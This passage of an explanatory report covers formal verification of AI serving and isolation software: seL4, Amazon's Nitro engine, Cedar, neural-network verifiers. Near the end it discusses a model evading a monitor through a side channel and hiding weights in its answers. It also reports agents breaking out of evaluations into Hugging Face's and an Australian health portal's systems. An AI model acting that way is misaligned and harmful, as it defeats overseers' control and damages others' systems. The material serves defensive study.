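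Paged attention divides the cache into small blocks, which can lie anywhere in memory, and each request has a table listing where its blocks are. If each block holds 16 tokens, token 37 is entry 5 of block 2, counting from zero, since 37 = 2 × 16 + 5. If the table lists memory block 91 for block 2, the server reads entry 5 there. A proof must show that the table always leads to the right token's key and value, that the server never writes to a block that another request is using, and that it reuses a block only when no table points to it. If the server frees block 91 too early, another customer's text could influence the answer.

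Prefix caching lets a server compute the keys and values once for text that begins many requests, such as a company's standard instructions, and then reuse them. Because a token's key and value can depend on everything before it, two requests may share a stored block only if their texts are identical from the first token to the end of the block. The weights must also be the same, so the server has to discard the cache when it loads a new model. If the server looks up stored text by a short fingerprint, the proof must either assume that different texts never share a fingerprint or require the server to compare the texts. Reuse also makes answers faster, which can reveal that somebody else recently sent the same text, and the invariant doesn't prevent that.

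Some answers in a batch of requests are much longer than others, so a server that uses continuous batching removes finished requests after every token and puts waiting ones in their place. The invariant is that each request's output is the same as if it had run alone. In practice, this depends on correct bookkeeping. If request D takes the row that request B has just left, the length, block table and sampling settings for that row must all be D's. A server could satisfy this invariant and still leave some request waiting forever, so protection against denial of service needs a separate theorem that every request eventually gets an answer.

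Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL recently began Keystone, a project that aims to prove that a high-performance server with such optimizations refines the mathematical function. The researchers are concerned about denial of service as well as failures of isolation. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency pays for Keystone through its Safeguarded AI program. According to its page on the program, the agency is providing £22 million for eight new projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware correct.

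### Rounding

The clean specification is a function on real numbers, which chips only approximate. A standard 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits. Near 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart. So 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

Both programs compute the same function on the real numbers, so a proof over the reals would show that they are equivalent. The exponential identity that FlashAttention relies on also holds only approximately once the chip rounds. A theorem about the numbers a chip produces must either fix the order of operations or bound the error.

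In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) had language models write kernels for 30 small tasks and prove that each kernel gives exactly the same 32-bit results as a reference program in PyTorch, the usual framework for building neural networks. Where a kernel adds many numbers, the specification fixes the order of addition. The exponential function has no exact 32-bit definition that all hardware follows, so the proofs treat it as an unknown function that both programs call in the same way. The proofs therefore apply to running code only if both programs use the same exponential function.

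This strictness caught an error that a proof over the real numbers would have missed. A model had written ReLU as "if y is less than 0, return 0, otherwise return y". Computer arithmetic has a negative zero, which doesn't count as less than zero, so the kernel returned negative zero where the reference returned ordinary zero. The model's next attempt matched the reference on every input, but the automatic prover couldn't prove this and rejected it too. The equivalence proofs cover only a sequential version of each kernel, so a second tool had to prove that there were no races. Claude Opus 5, the better of the two models tested, passed both checks on 22 of the 30 tasks.

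Fixing the order rules out many optimizations, because fast kernels often get their speed by splitting a long sum into pieces and adding the pieces in a different order. An error bound permits this. If a program adds n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, in any order and without overflow, the result differs from the exact sum by at most about

(n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

For the example above, the bound is about 24, while the actual error was 1 in one order and 0 in the other. Bounds that hold for all inputs are often this loose, and they grow as errors pass from layer to layer.

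Even a tight bound on the scores doesn't guarantee the same text. Suppose the server always picks the token with the highest score, and each computed score is within ε of the exact one. If the best token's exact score leads by more than 2ε, the server will pick it. If the lead is smaller, rounding can change the choice, and all the text after it may differ. Continuous batching can also change the rounding, because fast libraries may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. A request can therefore get a slightly different result depending on how many others arrive at the same time. Keystone's researchers, or anyone else who wants to prove that a request's output is the same as if it had run alone, must either use kernels whose order of addition doesn't depend on the batch or prove only that the scores agree to within ε.

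### Three bugs in Claude's servers

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline entirely to infrastructure bugs and describes them in enough detail that we can ask which theorems would have ruled them out. Anthropic's usual evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

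From August 5, some requests to Anthropic's model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. This affected 0.8 percent of requests at first, but a routine change to load balancing made it worse, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31. A proof that the router sends every request to a server configured for that type of request would have excluded this bug, even after the load balancing change, because it would hold for any pattern of traffic. This is about as hard to prove as the theorem about the access list. Proofs about each server separately would not have helped, because the long-text servers may have computed exactly what their configuration specified.

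On August 25 a misconfiguration reached some servers running on Google's TPU chips. An optimization there occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word. The theorem that excludes this fault is an infrastructure guarantee, even though the fault looks to a user like one in the model. It states that for all weights and inputs, the probabilities the server uses are within ε of the specified ones. The proof would have to cover the configuration as well as the code. Like the overflow theorem with its entry check, the theorem could hold for every configuration on an approved list, and the server would not start with any other.

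The last bug had two causes, and a verified compiler would have prevented only one of them. Before drawing a token, the server discards the improbable ones. Claude's probabilities were 16-bit numbers, but the TPU compiler was allowed to run some steps in 32 bits for speed. Different steps could therefore get different results for which token was the most probable, and the server sometimes discarded that token. Suppose one step finds the highest probability in 16 bits and another keeps only tokens whose 32-bit probability is at least that high. If the top token's probability is 0.4002, the first step rounds it up to about 0.4004, and the second discards the token because 0.4002 is lower.

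The compiler worked correctly, since the extra precision was a documented setting that was on by default. A theorem like CompCert's would have held, and the token would still have vanished. Ruling out the error would have required a proof that the most probable token always survives, whichever precision the compiler picks for each step. An attempt at that proof would have failed and exposed the problem.

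Anthropic had worked around this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 its engineers fixed what they took to be the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a compiler bug. The server used a fast, approximate operation to find the most probable tokens, and for some batch sizes the compiled version returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before and after this one and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same request could succeed once and fail the next time. A proof that the compiled operation refines its specification would have ruled out the bug, provided the specification required the most probable token to be in the result. Anthropic has since switched to the exact operation, which is easier to specify. It must return k tokens, and no token it leaves out may be more probable than one it returns.

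## Proofs about isolation and access control

A server that computes every answer correctly may still have to run programs that nobody trusts. Cloud providers run whatever their customers upload, and a coding assistant may run code that a language model has just written. Nobody can verify all these programs in advance, but people can prove that the software underneath confines every program, no matter what the program does.

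Confining a program starts with limiting the memory it can use. When a program uses an address, the processor looks up the physical location in that program's table, so address 1,000 might lead to location 51,000 for one program and 84,000 for another. A program can't read or write a location that its table doesn't contain. Only the innermost software, such as an operating system's kernel, may change the tables, and a single bug there can give any program access to all of the machine's memory.

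### Integrity and confidentiality

Suppose programs A and B share a machine. We can write the machine's state as (a, b), where a is everything that belongs to A and b is everything that belongs to B.

Integrity means that one party can't alter another's state. If the machine goes from (a, b) to (a′, b′) while B is running, then a′ must equal a.

Confidentiality, which means that A can't learn B's secrets, is harder to define. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) explains that comparing the state before and after a step can show that A's part changed, but not what A learned. The standard definition, noninterference, therefore compares two runs. One starts from (a, b₁) and the other from (a, b₂), so only B's part differs. If A's part is the same at the end of both runs for every choice of b₁ and b₂, then A has learned nothing about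 B.

Suppose a machine has 100 megabytes of memory for A and B to share, and B takes 10 megabytes if its secret bit is 0 and 20 if the bit is 1. If A asks how much memory is free, the answer is 90 megabytes when the bit is 0 and 80 when it is 1. B never wrote to A's memory, so integrity holds, but A now knows the bit. An attempt to prove noninterference would fail here even if nobody had thought of free memory as a leak.

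Most systems need some communication, so practical versions of both definitions refer to a policy that lists who may write to or learn from whom. A policy can also require information to take a particular route, for example by letting a program with secrets send data outside only through a filter. A company could use such a policy to check everything a model sends out, though it would still have to show that the filter catches the right things.

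### What seL4's proofs establish

In the operating-system kernel seL4, a program can act on a piece of memory or on another program only if it holds a capability, a token that names the object and the permitted actions. The kernel stores the capabilities where programs can't forge them.

The integrity theorem guarantees that a single call to the kernel changes only what the policy lets the calling program change. With this theorem alone, B could still use one call to acquire a capability for A's memory and then write to it, so a second theorem guarantees that no call gives a program more rights than the policy allows. Since both theorems hold for every call, they hold for any sequence of calls, by the same kind of induction that covers access lists of any length. Klein and colleagues point out that the protected memory stays unchanged no matter what code the untrusted program runs, so the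 theorem would also apply to code from a very capable and hostile AI.

Among other conditions, the policy must not let an untrusted program pass its rights to a program in another group, because nobody could then predict what the second program would be able to do.

The team proved these theorems about seL4's specification, which is much simpler than its C code. They had already proved that the code refines the specification, meaning that it does only what the specification allows, so integrity also holds for the code. This saved a great deal of work, as the integrity proof took 7.4 person-months, compared with about 20 person-years for the refinement proof.

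Confidentiality doesn't carry over so easily. Suppose A can read a number that the specification lets the kernel set to either 0 or 1. A kernel that sets it to 0 when B's secret bit is 1, and to 1 otherwise, is a correct refinement because the specification allows both results, but it lets A work out B's secret. To rule this out, the team had to remove every such choice that a program could observe and then repair the earlier proofs. This took 18.5 of the 40.7 person-months they spent on confidentiality.

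They also had to change the kernel. Its original scheduler could choose which program to run next based on what other programs were doing, so A could learn something about B from when A got to run. The new scheduler rotates through the isolated groups in a fixed order. The theorem also requires the system to switch off all interrupts except the timer's, because seL4 doesn't isolate one group's interrupts from another's. Device drivers therefore have to check their devices repeatedly for new events.

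### What the proofs cost

About 110,000 of the 165,000 lines in seL4's refinement proof show that an intermediate design refines the specification, and the other 55,000 show that the C code refines the design (Klein 2009). According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, leaving out the start-up code. Of the 20 person-years spent on the proof, about nine went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years.

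Testing and early use had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the main verification work began, and verification uncovered another 144. Most were simple mistakes, such as typos or code that nobody had updated after a change to the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

The work needed to re-verify a later change depends on what the change affects. Small optimizations took little work, but a new kind of single-use capability, which changed less than 5 percent of the code, broke assumptions throughout the proof and took about a person-year to re-verify. AI companies change their serving software constantly, so a proof that takes a lot of work to repair may be of little use to them even if somebody else pays for the first version. This is one reason why reducing the work that proofs require could matter so much.

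seL4's developers report that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since they finished that proof in 2009, or an integrity defect since they finished the integrity proof. This is their own account, but the kernel has had more than 15 years of tests and use. Over the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. The unverified code is a useful comparison because the same people wrote it with the same care.

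The theorems don't fit a typical AI server, however. seL4's developers list the versions that run on several processor cores among the unverified versions in which they have found defects. The proofs also assume that every device with direct access to memory behaves correctly, so the developers conclude that the theorems apply only if the drivers of such devices are verified. A GPU reads and writes a server's main memory directly, and its driver and firmware, the software inside the device, contain far more code than seL4. Some machines have a unit that restricts which memory each device can reach, but then a proof would have to cover that unit and the code that sets it up.

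### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

Cloud providers run many customers' virtual machines on one physical machine. The software that manages them, called a hypervisor, normally controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach. It also does a lot of other work, so it is large and hard to verify. Amazon moved control of these tables into a much smaller program beneath its hypervisor, which protects customers from the hypervisor as well as from each other. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) announced the program in December 2025 for servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processors.

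Amazon's engineers wrote the engine in a restricted form of the programming language Rust, with verification in mind from the start. They proved in Isabelle that every operation, such as creating a virtual machine or giving it memory, does what the specification requires. The proofs also rule out crashes, endless loops and invalid uses of memory. The engineers proved integrity in the sense above, that an operation on one virtual machine leaves another's private state unchanged. Their confidentiality theorem is a form of noninterference that makes an exception for information a virtual machine is permitted to release. They used other tools to verify the locks that let several processor cores run the engine at once.

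The models and proofs total about 260,000 lines of Isabelle. This isn't directly comparable with seL4's 165,000 lines because that figure counts only the refinement proof. Mulligan says the guarantees depend on the modeling assumptions being accurate. The main proofs are about Rust code, so the compiler is presumably part of the trusted base.

The engine is important because a large company relies on it to protect customers' data in a commercial service. Engineers could take the same approach with other systems too large to verify, by finding the few operations that can break isolation and moving them into a small program. However, Graviton5 is a CPU, so the proofs don't cover isolation between customers sharing a GPU.

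### Cedar and the policy it applies

Isolation software controls which memory a program can reach. Whether a particular user may open a particular file is a question for access-control software. The three-line function that searched a list of users and files was a tiny example. Companies usually want to write general rules instead of listing every pair, and Amazon released an open-source language for this, Cedar, in 2023. Two Cedar rules might look like this:

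```
permit (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
when { principal.team == resource.team };

forbid (principal, action, resource)
unless { principal.employed };
```

The first rule lets people read their own team's files, and the second denies every request from people who no longer work at the company. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does, so the order of the rules doesn't matter.

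Cedar's developers wrote a compact model of the engine in Lean and proved that it follows this principle. They also proved that if their validator accepts a set of rules, those rules won't fail with most kinds of type error, such as adding a name to a number. But customers run a separate, faster program written in Rust. To check that it matches the model, the developers run both on millions of random rules and requests and compare the answers. They report that the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator and that random testing exposed 21 more in various parts of Cedar.

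When people call Cedar verified, they mean that it has a proved model and heavily tested code. This is weaker than seL4's chain of proofs, because testing could miss a difference between the model and the code that appears only on rare inputs, as with the access function that stopped after 1,000 rules. But it takes much less work to maintain, because the developers can optimize the Rust code without repairing a proof about it.

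Even a complete proof of the Rust engine would show only that it correctly applies the company's rules, which may not be the rules the company needs. If someone stores the payroll in a folder that belongs to the sales team, the first rule lets every salesperson read it. The second rule keeps Dana out only if the personnel office has updated her record.

Cedar's developers also provide an analyzer that translates rules into logical formulas. It can determine, for instance, whether a new set of rules would allow any request that the old set denies, and give an example if so. An administrator can also use it to check reliably whether anyone outside the finance team can read the payroll. But the administrator has to think of that question, and analyzing the rules won't reveal that Dana's record is out of date.

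### Bugs around verified code

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three systems that researchers had built and verified. Such systems spread data over several computers and have to keep it consistent when messages get lost or machines fail. Fonseca's team found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the operating system, for example to use the network or the disk. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. The team found no mistakes in the verified protocols, the part that programmers find hardest to get right.

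The two faults in the verified zlib in 2026, one in Lean's runtime and one in an unverified file parser, follow the same pattern, as do the defects around seL4. These cases are fairly good evidence that proofs work where they apply. They also show the value of testing the code at the edge of a verified component, which was the most common source of trouble in the 2017 study. That study is also a reason not to regard a system as safe just because its core is verified, since a server that crashes in its networking code is as unavailable to users as one that crashes in its core.

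Some failures don't involve faulty code. In certain memory chips, a program that reads the same rows many thousands of times in quick succession can flip bits in neighboring rows. This may change another program's memory, even though the first program never wrote to it and the kernel worked correctly. The integrity theorem assumes hardware on which this can't happen.

Side channels are a more persistent problem for confidentiality. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. Suppose A fills the cache with its own data. B then reads one of two table entries, depending on a secret bit, and each entry pushes a different piece of A's data out of the cache. When A reads its data again, it can work out the bit from which piece takes longer to arrive.

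A reads the same values in both runs, so noninterference holds in a model that describes only the contents of memory, but it would be false if the model included how long each read takes. Klein and colleagues note that their theorem implies very little about timing, because none of their models represent time. The kernel can reduce the leak by clearing or dividing the cache, but proving that nothing leaks would require an exact account of everything inside the processor that affects timing, which manufacturers rarely publish.

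A confidentiality proof covers only the attacks its model can represent, though people outside the field may take "provably secure" to mean secure against every attack. The proof does cover every attack that relies on an ordinary programming mistake in the verified code, so an attacker has to look for something the model leaves out.

### Is formal verification overrated?

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a testing library called Hypothesis, bases much of his criticism on gaps of this kind. He distinguishes the property people want, the system's specification, its implementation and reality, and argues that each step from one to the next is substantially difficult. In the payroll example, the property is that only the right people read the file, the specification is the set of rules and how to apply them, the implementation is the engine, and reality includes Dana's out-of-date record. He also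 criticizes plans to prove an AI safe relative to a model of the world, because someone must then show that the model is accurate. In his view this moves the problem without solving it, and he would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

The objection is strong against promises of provably safe AI, but much weaker against isolation software. A refinement proof closes the gap between specification and implementation. Integrity and confidentiality theorems also narrow the gap between property and specification, because "B cannot change A's memory" is close to what people want and easier to judge than thousands of lines describing how the kernel behaves. The gap to reality remains, but moving the problem there can make it easier, since a reviewer of seL4 can concentrate on a short list of assumptions instead of searching thousands of lines of C for mistakes. That list comes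 from the proof, so the proof also helps with the threat analysis that Hatfield-Dodds prefers.

Hatfield-Dodds describes verification as an important part of a portfolio of methods and broadly favors using AI to develop verified software, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) gives an idea of how large the rest of the portfolio has to be, proposing 262 security controls against 31 likely routes by which organized criminals or insiders might attack a model's weights. A proof that the access-control software works would not stop an employee with legitimate access to the weights from selling them.

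Several layers of defense provide more protection than one only if they don't all fail together. Suppose a company runs a model in one virtual machine and its monitoring program in another, on the same processor. If the model can use a side channel to learn what the monitor checks for, it may be able to avoid detection, even though the company counted isolation and monitoring as separate layers. A proof makes such dependence easier to find because the company can compare the proof's listed assumptions with what the other layers rely on.

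### Data centers designed for proofs

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes designing an entire facility around these ideas. The facility would run trained models while protecting them from the most capable state attackers. Its designers would divide the system strictly into parts and connect some of them with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. They would verify the protocols for moving data between parts and leave out every unnecessary feature, from the overall concept down to the circuits.

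This plan avoids several of the obstacles above. Small components with few features are easier to specify and verify, and because the software stays fixed, nobody has to repair the proofs every week. A data diode enforces part of the policy in hardware, so that part doesn't depend on software being correct. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, software that users can't readily update, and tight restrictions on physical access. RAND therefore recommends such centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use. It considers the necessary technology proven but recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the centers don't yet have a track record like seL4's.

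Protection of the weights also has a natural numerical form. The server has to let answers out, and a hostile model or an accomplice could hide parts of the weights in them. Suppose the weights take up 1 trillion bytes and the answers consist of tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, each of which can carry at most about 2 bytes of information. If a verified component lets out no more than 1,000 tokens per second, then copying all the weights through the answers takes at least

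10¹² / (1,000 × 2) = 5 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about 16 years. This bound holds for any weights and any hiding method, as long as the weights can't be compressed and the answers are the only way out. At 10 million tokens per second, which would suit a large public service, the same calculation gives about 14 hours. The theorem would be equally true in both cases, but it would provide useful protection only in a small facility, or if the company also prevented anyone from collecting most of the answers.

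The limit also does nothing about what a short answer contains, and a few hundred tokens are enough for the sabotaging model's password function.

### Models that got into other organizations' systems

Suppose a company tests a model in a sandbox that is meant to let it reach one internal server and nothing else. The model might get further for any of these reasons:

- **Faulty code.** The sandbox has a bug and forwards a request that its rules forbid.
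- **Wrong configuration.** Someone left an extra address in the rules, and the sandbox correctly forwards the request.
- **Use of granted access.** The company deliberately let the model browse the web for research, and the model uses that permission to attack a website.

A proof that the sandbox enforces its rules excludes only the bug. The proof can hold and the model can still get out if the sandbox is configured wrongly or the company grants too much access. Better tools can reduce configuration errors. For example, seL4's developers built a program that reads a description of the intended rights and sets up the system to match. By 2014 they had proved the program's design correct, but not yet its C code. The description can still contain an address that shouldn't be there. To avoid granting too much access, the company has to decide what the model should be allowed to do before anyone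 can prove that the software enforces that decision.

Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* reports that in the summer of 2026, a system using OpenAI's models was being evaluated for its hacking abilities when it broke into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The article attributes the break-in to a "security loophole", which could mean faulty code or a wrong configuration. If the cause was faulty code, a proof would have ruled it out, provided that someone had chosen to verify the affected program and had stated the right property.

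The evaluation was a second boundary. A verified sandbox that let the system reach only its intended targets would have prevented the attack, whatever weakness Hugging Face had. This boundary may have failed because of a bug, its settings or the system's permission to use the internet, and only a bug would be a reason for more proofs about sandbox code. According to Tech Policy Press, Hugging Face stopped the break-in by itself five days before OpenAI traced it to one of OpenAI's own tests. The defense that worked was therefore Hugging Face's monitoring.

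The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) mentions another case, in which a rogue OpenAI agent infiltrated the data portal of Australia's public health system. This description fits all three kinds of failure. To classify the case, an investigator would need to know which rule the portal should have applied to the agent's requests, whether the portal's settings contained that rule, and whether the code enforced it.

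## How proofs about trained networks work and how far they reach

A verified sandbox works whichever model runs inside it, so its designers don't need to examine the weights. Proving something about a model's answers requires both the weights and a requirement for the answers to meet. For most tasks, nobody knows how to write that requirement. For example, people train networks to recognize stop signs because there is no formula for which photographs show one. Most research has therefore focused on a property that can be stated without defining the correct answer for every input.

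### The network's own answer as the reference

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that even very accurate image classifiers could change their answer when someone altered the pixels by amounts too small to see. A network shouldn't do that, and this requirement is easy to state exactly. Let x̂ be a particular image, written as a list of pixel values, and let label(x) be the network's answer for an image x. The network is locally robust at x̂ if

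for every x: if |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, then label(x) = label(x̂).

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version for networks that output numbers, in which the output may change by at most some small δ. The formula requires the network to give the same answer throughout a small box around x̂ as it gives for x̂ itself, and neither version refers to stop signs. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, ε = 1/255 lets every pixel value move by one step.

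This makes the property provable, but it also limits how useful a proof is. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, local robustness requires the same mistake throughout the box. Researchers can avoid this by starting from images whose labels a person has checked. They can't do much about the size of the box, which contains only near-copies of one image. A photograph of the same sign taken an hour later differs by more than one step in most of its pixels, so the proof doesn't cover it. Ideally a specification would cover every input the network will receive in use. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that usually nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that set, so people settle for small regions around the examples in the training data.

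### A proof in two cases

Consider the function

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1,

and suppose we want to prove that y is never more than 1. This is the small network from earlier with x in place of x₁ − x₂, so y is just the absolute value of x and the claim is obviously true. In a network with thousands of neurons nobody can see the shape of the function, and a verifier has to calculate.

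The simplest calculation uses intervals. Since x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak, because the calculation ignores that both terms depend on the same x and can't both be 1.

Splitting the range at x = 0 fixes this. If x is between 0 and 1, then ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, then ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(−x) = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every x in the range, which completes the proof.

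Within each case, every neuron is fixed as either on (it passes its input through) or off (it returns zero), so the network reduces to multiplication and addition, which is easy to analyze. The problem is the number of cases. One split settled both neurons in this example, but in general each neuron whose input could have either sign needs its own split, and n such neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases, or up to about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

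### Exact solving and the aircraft networks

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, was the first widely known tool to handle a network of about that size exactly. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities. Reluplex first solves the linear part of the problem without requiring each neuron's output to be the ReLU of its input. It then looks for neurons that violate this requirement and repairs them one at a time. It splits a neuron into its on and off cases only if repeated repairs fail, and many neurons never need splitting.

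Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that a method that was fast on every network would also be fast on thousands of famous hard problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The argument disguises a logic puzzle as a network. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values for some variables that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. For this clause, one neuron computes

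ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)),

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. The output is the sum of all these terms. It is never negative, and it reaches zero exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. So a proof that the output is always above zero is also a proof that the puzzle has no solution.

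This result is about the worst case, and networks trained for practical use are not built to encode puzzles. Reluplex's main test was ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons, about 13,000 weights and five inputs, which are measurements such as the distance to the other aircraft and its angle. Engineers who understood the task wrote the requirements. For example, if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not output "clear of conflict". This is a much better specification than local robustness because it comes from knowledge about flying and covers a range of situations. The engineers could write it because each input is a number with a known physical meaning.

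The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools have now settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a violation in the other 47. For each violation, they give a specific set of measurements that produces the forbidden answer, which shows engineers where the network fails.

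### Bounds that keep track of the input

Most of this speedup came from better bounds. Intervals gave y ≤ 2 because they discarded the connection between the two neurons. Linear bounds preserve it. For z between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) lies on or below the straight line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x cancels, and the proof needs no cases at all.

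A lower bound works similarly, except that we can choose the line. For any slope α between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least αz. With slope α for the first neuron and α′ for the second, y ≥ (α − α′)x. If α = 1 and α′ = 0, this gives only y ≥ −1. If the slopes are equal, it gives y ≥ 0, which is the best possible. α,β-CROWN, the strongest verifier in recent competitions, adjusts all such slopes together to get the tightest bound, using the same kind of step-by-step improvement used to train networks. The calculations are mostly large matrix multiplications, so they run well on a GPU.

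Linear bounds are sometimes too loose. ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is zero for every x, but the upper line for the first term and the best lower line for the second give only a bound of 1/2. Trained networks contain many neurons that partly cancel in this way. When the bounds are too loose, the verifier uses a procedure called branch and bound. It picks a neuron that could be on or off, splits the problem into two smaller ones, and computes new bounds for each. If the bound in one branch is good enough, the verifier can skip the cases below it. In a network with 300 undetermined neurons, a good enough bound after ten splits settles 2²⁹⁰ cases at once.

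The β in the tool's name is a multiplier used to include the splits in the bound calculation. In the branch where a neuron's input z is at least zero, βz can't be negative for any β ≥ 0, so adding it to an upper bound keeps the bound valid. The tool searches for the β that makes the bound smallest over the whole set of inputs. This accounts for the split without a slower general-purpose solver.

A branch-and-bound method of this kind is complete if it would settle every question given unlimited time. Incomplete methods compute bounds and stop. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues explain in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that these cope with larger networks and never miss a violation, but may fail to prove a property that is true. The 2026 competition shows how much splitting adds. SuperSimple, an intentionally minimal entry that computed linear bounds without splitting, proved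 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982.

Developers can also train a network so that its bounds are tight, but the network then gets more answers wrong. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way with current methods. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, one of them labels 83.5 percent of the test images correctly, and for 66.0 percent the label is both correct and provably robust at ε = 2/255. At ε = 8/255, the best of these networks labels only 57.7 percent correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify about 35 percent. Ordinary networks label more than 95 percent of these images correctly. A company that wanted the guarantee would have to accept many more errors on ordinary images in exchange for protection against rare, deliberate attacks.

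### Randomized smoothing

Solvers and bounds have to follow the arithmetic of every layer, but randomized smoothing only needs to run the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put the method into its standard form in 2019. It runs the network on many copies of an image, each with random noise added to every pixel, and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this whole procedure, called the "smoothed" classifier, and not to the original network.

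Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network answers "stop sign" with probability p > 1/2 when someone adds noise to x̂. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below t, and choose t so that Φ(t) = p. Then the smoothed classifier answers "stop sign" for every image whose distance from x̂ is less than

R = σt.

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The formula can be understood by treating the noisy copies of x̂ as a cloud of points, which moves by a distance d when the image does. The probability of "stop sign" falls fastest if all the points with that answer lie on one side of a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight toward the other side. Even then, the probability falls only from Φ(t) to Φ(t − d/σ), which is above one half when d < σt. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, t is about 2.33 and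 R is about 0.58.

The theorem holds for any network, whatever its weights, and only p depends on the particular network. Similarly, the overflow theorem holds for any weights that pass a check when the server loads them. But nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so people estimate it from thousands of noisy samples. The usual settings leave a one-in-a-thousand chance that the certificate is wrong. Each answer the deployed system gives also requires many runs of the network.

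Because the method never looks inside the network, it works for much larger ones. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of test images at a distance of 0.5 on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs in a thousand classes. That sounds generous until one works out what it allows. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 pixel values in the usual format. Spread evenly over all of them, a distance of 0.5 lets each value change by

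0.5 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0013,

about a third of one brightness step. Alternatively, an attacker could change a single value by half its range. A sticker on a stop sign would go far beyond either.

### How much the tools can prove in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives a fairly good picture of what solvers and bound-based tools can do. Organizers supply networks and properties in standard formats and run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. In the main track of 2026 there were 3,373 problems, of which α,β-CROWN settled 3,164, or 94 percent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. These are some of its results, from Ladner and colleagues:

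| Networks | Weights | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Engineers' requirements | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Robustness, trends and expected ranges | 62 of 62 |
| Generated road images | 500,000 to 68 million | Image shows a car at the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
| Small images, three training methods | 575,000 to 1.1 million | Local robustness | 152 of 180 |
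| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Local robustness | 160 of 200 |
| Networks trained to be provable | not listed | Local robustness, mostly hard cases | 38 of 60 |

The 94 percent counts counterexamples as well as proofs, so it doesn't mean that most networks are provably safe. In the row for small images, 127 of the 152 results were counterexamples, which means that most of those networks were not robust. The number also depends on which problems people submitted. Almost a third of the total, 1,080 problems, came from one set about networks with some 4,000 weights, and other sets leave out the easy images on purpose. The mix changes each year, so the totals don't measure progress either. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 2,575 settled problems for the same tool, but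 on 16 sets of benchmarks instead of 24.

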